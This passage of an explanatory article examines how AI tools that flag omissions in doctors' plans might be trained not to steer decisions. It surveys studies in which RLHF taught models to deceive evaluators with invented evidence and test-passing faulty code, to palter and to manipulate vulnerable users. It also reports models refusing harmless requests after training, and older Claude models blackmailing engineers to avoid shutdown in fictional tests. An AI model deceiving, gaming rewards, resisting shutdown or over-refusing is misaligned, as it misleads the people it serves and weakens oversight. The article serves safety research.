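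This measure isn't perfect, because a doctor can think hard about a trivial gap and honestly overrate it. A lottery would separate that mistake from the influence of the AI's implied opinion. For half the cases, the AI picks the gap it considers most important. For the other half, a computer draws one at random from all the gaps the AI found. The screen shows the doctor which method was used. The researchers then compare the AI-picked cases with only those lottery cases that drew the gap the AI would have picked, so both groups of doctors have read the same true sentence about the same patient. If more of them change their plans when the AI chose it, the difference is due to the AI's implied opinion rather than the fact. With five gaps per plan, only about one lottery case in five would count, so this test would need even more doctors than the main trial.

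## Could a model be trained not to steer?

Language models learn partly from rewards, so developers can train a model to do less of any behaviour they can score, and they can at least partly measure steering. But most chatbots have also learned from people's approval, which an AI can win by persuading people as well as by being right.

### When approval is the reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem with two small models, now long out of date. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Both then went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with rewards designed to imitate people's judgements. Before and after this training, 45 people judged the models' work, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each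 program.

Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators also became worse at their job:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers: judgements that were wrong | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Answers: wrong ones that evaluators approved | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs: judgements that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After the models were trained, people judging answers did worse than chance. The question-answering model had learned to defend wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because people checking code mostly wrote simple tests. It learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

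Cherry-picking is the more worrying habit in a model that flags omissions, because it can mislead even when every quotation is accurate. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF made a similar habit more common in a marketplace test: paltering, or misleading people with true statements. RLHF also raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. Averages can hide such habits. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and Carroll trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

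Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a weight that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. This gives

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average weight of agreeing answers ÷ average weight of correcting answers).

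Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 4. If training gives agreeing answers twice the average weight of correcting ones, the odds become 2 to 4 and the model agrees 33% of the time. Shapira and colleagues tested how often real rewards favour agreement. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of many replies made agreement more common, and on the rest it made agreement less common. Rewarding approval therefore doesn't always make a model agree more, but it does so often enough to matter.

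Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to cancel the extra weight, so in the example the model would go back to agreeing 20% of the time. This stops training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove what was already there. It also requires detecting agreement reliably, and Shapira and colleagues warn that neutrality is hard to distinguish from soft endorsement.

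Rewarding persuasion directly has worse effects. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had a model play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. Another model played a juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in that probability. For the smaller of the two main models tested, training increased the average change from 49 points to 86 with a juror who started at 10%. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, tasks they hadn't trained on.

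No people took part in that experiment, so it doesn't show how far real jurors would have moved. But the result is a good reason never to reward an AI for changing a doctor's plan, or for the share of its flags that doctors act on. Rewarding it when the doctor's final decision is right could also encourage steering, because an AI that is usually right could earn that reward by hinting at its own answer.

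### Paying for true and important flags

The reward could instead depend only on the flag and the case. Researchers could remove a necessary step from a sound plan and reward the model for finding the gap, much as contractors planted bugs to train CriticGPT. Whether a flag is true is fairly easy to check against the record. Its importance could be

chance that filling the gap changes the best decision × harm avoided if it does.

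Suppose missing a heart attack does 100 units of harm. If a repeat troponin test would reveal a heart attack in 5% of patients like the man with chest pain, the missing test is worth 5 points. If asking about family history would reveal a heart attack in 1% of them, that gap is worth 1 point. The formula is based on the best decision for the patient, whatever this doctor decides, so a flag earns the same reward if the doctor considers it and keeps the plan.

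Wei and colleagues' attempt to reduce manipulation by their prosecutor models is some evidence that rewards of this kind can work. They deducted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misleading or coercive tactic that a judge model found in a trial. This reduced the average number of such tactics by about 55%, and by 60% to 72% in models that had first learned from examples of clean arguments. Persuasiveness grew by only about a quarter to a half, whereas rewarding belief change alone had increased it by 75% in the smaller model and more than doubled it in the larger one. The smaller gain is a drawback for a prosecutor, but an AI that only flags gaps doesn't need to be persuasive.

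The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The same model played the juror and judged tactics both during training and in the final test, so the prosecutors may partly have learned to use tactics it fails to detect. The penalty also worked better against coercion than against distortion, and distortion is the greater danger in a list of flags. The researchers counted anchoring as an acceptable tactic, so a prosecutor could use it to steer the juror without losing reward.

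Teaching the models to recognise invented claims made them nearly perfect at it, but they used about as many misleading and coercive tactics as before. A model that can tell a fair flag from an unfair one may therefore still write unfair ones.

Importance is also harder to score than truth. In Kano, physicians who had examined the patients and reviewers who had only read the notes disagreed about which plans were better, so they would probably have scored gaps differently too. If a language model does the scoring, training may produce flags that sound important enough to score well, which is the approval problem with a different judge. Even accurate scores can favour one conclusion, because a missed heart attack does so much harm that most of the highest-scoring gaps will be reasons to admit.

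### Hiding the conclusion, or learning to ignore it

A model can't flatter or oppose a conclusion it doesn't know, so the designers of the ICLR tool withheld the reviewers' scores from the AI. An experiment in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much hiding an opinion can achieve. The researchers gave a small model multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. As the model read each question, they replaced its internal activations, the numbers it computes at each step, with those it computed for the same question without the suggestion. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

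Hiding the conclusion of a medical plan is harder, because the rest of the plan usually reveals it. A prescription for painkillers and no request for a bed imply that the man is going home. Removing the treatment as well would stop the AI from checking it. The AI would also miss gaps that exist only because of the conclusion. A plan to discharge the man should say when he ought to come back, but an AI that doesn't know he is leaving can't notice that this advice is missing.

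Consistency training, the main subject of the same study, lets the model see everything but trains it to respond as if the opinion weren't there. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, first recorded the model's reply to each question without the user's suggestion. They then trained the model to give that same reply when the suggestion was present. In another version, they trained the internal activations to match instead of the words. The table shows how often three of the models avoided the wrong answer the user had suggested:

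| Model | Before training | Trained to match words | Trained to match activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed in the two Gemma models and fell by one to three points in Gemini. The gains were smallest in Gemini, the most capable of the three, which had the least room to improve.

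To adapt the method to flags, researchers could delete the conclusion from a draft, record the model's flags, and train it to raise the same ones whether the draft concludes "admit" or "discharge". Nobody would have to write ideal flags by hand. But the model would be learning from its own flags, so if it raised trivial gaps, it would learn to raise them consistently. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can also make a model consistently unsafe if its original replies were unsafe.

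They also warn that models may learn to ignore too much. When they used the word-matching method to make Gemini resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules), it refused more harmless requests that resembled them. On one test, the share it answered fell from 98% to 73%. Mixing in examples of harmless requests might prevent this, but they didn't try it. A model trained to ignore a doctor's conclusion might also ignore the reasons behind it, and then ask about something the doctor has already explained.

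### Removing the reason to change minds

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, address the more general problem of how to stop an AI from using something as a means to its goal. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, and give political beliefs as an example. They propose calculating the AI's reward as if its actions had no effect on the delicate part.

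In their illustration, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot could push the person into the river. An ordinary agent does so and collects the 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues make the person's position delicate and calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the robot goes the long way. In symbols, an ordinary agent chooses the action *a* that maximises the expected value of

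*U*(*a*, *Z*ₐ),

where *Z*ₐ is the state of the delicate part after action *a*. The new objective replaces this with

*U*(*a*, *Z*₀),

where *Z*₀ is the state it would have reached under some default action. If the person falls in by accident, the robot may still take the short path. It responds to the change but has no incentive to cause it.

For an AI that flags gaps, the obvious choice of delicate state is the doctor's belief about the patient, which a flag must change to help the patient. Suppose the AI is rewarded for a correct final decision, but the reward is calculated as if the doctor believed what they would have believed without the AI. Then no flag can increase the reward, so the AI has to be rewarded for the flag itself, as in the scheme based on truth and importance.

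The method is more useful when a model's flags affect its reward indirectly. Suppose the developer also wants to train the model on doctors' ratings of its flags. The model could raise its ratings by making doctors feel they had narrowly escaped a mistake. To treat the doctors' beliefs as delicate, the developer would have to calculate the ratings they would have given if the flags hadn't affected those beliefs. Those ratings can't be observed, so the developer would need a trustworthy simulation of doctors.

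Removing the incentive also doesn't remove the influence. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated system that recommends articles to users, whose tastes shift towards whatever they see. The method slowed this drift without much loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. The approach is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended side effects rarely do harm. Doctors' beliefs don't seem very stable. Mammogram readers missed more cancers when older software marked nothing, although that software had no incentive to reassure anyone.

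### When to stop and what to offer

Another approach is to train an assistant to leave important choices to the person. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) did this for assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. They aimed to increase empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Someone typing predictable code has little influence, because anyone could have guessed the result. So the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

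To find these points, Ellis and colleagues used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was in programs that people had written. They trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. If the next three words have probabilities of 90%, 90% and 80%, their combined probability is 65%. If the fourth has a probability of 40%, the combined probability falls to 26%, so with a threshold of 50% the assistant stops after three words.

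In a test with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. It also made 38% fewer suggestions. These results do not show that people made better decisions.

The method could go badly wrong with omissions, because it treats whatever is predictable as safe to fill in. If most doctors who diagnose a strained muscle send the patient home with painkillers, the assistant would finish the junior doctor's plan that way, completing the mistake instead of pointing out the missing test. The idea of stopping at a decision still carries over to other fields, provided that someone identifies the decisions without relying on the model's sense of what is usual.

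In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained a system to choose what kind of help to give people who were picking exercise programmes for fictitious patients. Its four options included a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, and a recommendation only on request. The system first learned from 142 people who had received these options at random. It took account of how certain the AI was and how much each person enjoyed thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

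In experiments with 316 and 964 people, the version trained for accuracy led to better decisions than the fixed kinds of help. Harvard's engineering school reports that in many cases people with this system outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The version trained to help people learn produced more learning than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition.

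The same method could choose between a flag, a question and silence. But accuracy is a poor reward for a system that shouldn't steer, because it would learn to recommend an answer whenever the AI is probably right. The choice of help can also reveal how confident the AI is. If doctors notice that they get a recommendation when the AI is confident and a question when it isn't, they can infer from a question that the AI is unsure.

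### A combined objective

Several of these methods fit together. In training, the model would comment on two versions of each plan that differ only in their conclusion. Its reward for the pair could be

sum of (importance − *c*) over all true flags − *e* × number of false flags − *λ* × number of mismatches.

Here *c* is a penalty for the time a reader spends on each flag, which discourages trivial flags, and *e* is the penalty for a false flag. A mismatch is a gap that the model flags in only one version although it matters about equally in both. The last term penalizes the model for failing the swap test, and *λ* sets the size of that penalty.

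The penalty has to spare gaps that depend on the conclusion. Take the four gaps from the earlier swap test and give them these invented values: 5 points for the missing troponin test, 3 for the missing question about long flights, and 1 each for the family history and for whether pressing on the chest hurts. Suppose also that the "discharge" plan lacks advice on when to come back and the "admit" plan lacks heart monitoring, each worth 4 points. With *c* at 2 and *λ* at 3, three models would score as follows:

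| Model | Without a swap penalty | Penalty spares gaps that depend on the conclusion | Penalty counts every difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning: raises the uneven flags from the earlier test, plus the missing advice or monitoring | 9 | 0 | −6 |
| Steady: flags the troponin and the flights in both versions, plus the missing advice or monitoring | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Narrow: flags only the troponin and the flights, in both versions | 8 | 8 | 8 |

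The narrow model scores better if the penalty counts every difference, but then the man goes home without being told when to come back. If the penalty exempts gaps that depend on the conclusion, the steady model scores better.

The steady model scores best even without a swap penalty, because a model gains nothing by leaning when the importance scores are accurate. The penalty matters when the scores are wrong. Suppose the scorer overrates the family history by 3 points whenever the draft says "discharge". Raising that flag then adds 4 points and subtracts 2, so the model gains by raising it only in that version. A 3-point penalty for the mismatch removes the gain. But if *λ* is too large, a model whose output varies from run to run may score best by never mentioning borderline gaps.

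Doctors would have to decide before training which gaps matter equally in both versions. For example, the missing question about flights may be less urgent if the man is staying in hospital, where someone else can ask it. If the model could influence the doctors' decision, it could get any difference excused.

A model could still pass by raising the same gaps in both versions but putting the alarming ones first whenever it disagreed with the draft, so the comparison should also cover order and tone. An AI judge that reads single replies wouldn't be enough. The scoring rules that Sturgeon and colleagues used deduct four points for subtle steering, such as biased framing, but a single reply doesn't show what the model would have flagged if the draft had reached the opposite conclusion. Developers should also keep the leakage test and the trials with doctors out of training, so that these remain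 independent checks.

### Written rules and trained character

Developers also write general rules for their models' behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Spec* aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. The company's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that models should help people make their own best decisions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* values autonomy partly because OpenAI would be ruling on moral questions on a very broad scale if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society.

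Like the ban on steering in pursuit of an agenda, these rules are mainly about whose purposes the AI serves. They don't specify how it should choose among true remarks. They are also statements of intent, so only tests can show how far a model follows them.

*Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved away from training its Claude models on a simple list of rules. The version of Claude's constitution published in January 2026 mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Explaining the reasons could suit a problem like steering, which takes too many forms to list, but it works only if the model applies those reasons in situations its training didn't cover.

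Evidence on whether a model could be trained not to steer is mixed. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where earlier models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on one test to about zero, although giving advice is very different from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

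Blackmail is far easier to recognise than a slightly one-sided list of flags, so success at preventing blackmail is weak evidence that training could prevent one-sided flagging. Training on cases like the test didn't improve the audits, and a model trained only on pairs of chest-pain plans could likewise learn to pass swap tests about chest pain and nothing else. Training should cover many fields and explain why fair selection matters, and the final test should use fields left out of training, such as hiring or grant reviews.

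Later training can also undo good habits. Wei and colleagues trained some of their prosecutors on clean arguments before rewarding them for persuasion. In the smaller model, training on arguments written by a stronger AI cut the number of misleading and coercive tactics by 45%, but most of the tactics soon returned once the model was rewarded for changing the juror's mind. Some models used a tactic even though their written reasoning mentioned that it was forbidden. A model that has learned to flag gaps fairly could similarly lose the habit if its developer later trains it on users' approval.

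Nobody seems to have published a model trained and tested to raise the same important gaps whichever way a draft goes, without pushing people towards a conclusion. Consistency training for political even-handedness is similar, but it compares the help an AI gives to opposite sides. The nearest match may be the system for supportive conversations in Manir and Oates (2026), *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*. It generates several replies and picks the one that scores highest for helpfulness and support for the user's autonomy, with deductions for coercion and encouraging dependence. Its replies scored 0.25 higher on this measure than those of a model trained on example conversations, and 0.07 higher than those of models trained on preferences. Some improvement was to be expected, because the system selects its replies using the same kind of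 score. The score also rates how a reply treats the user, so a respectful reply that mentions only the reasons to stay in a job could do well.
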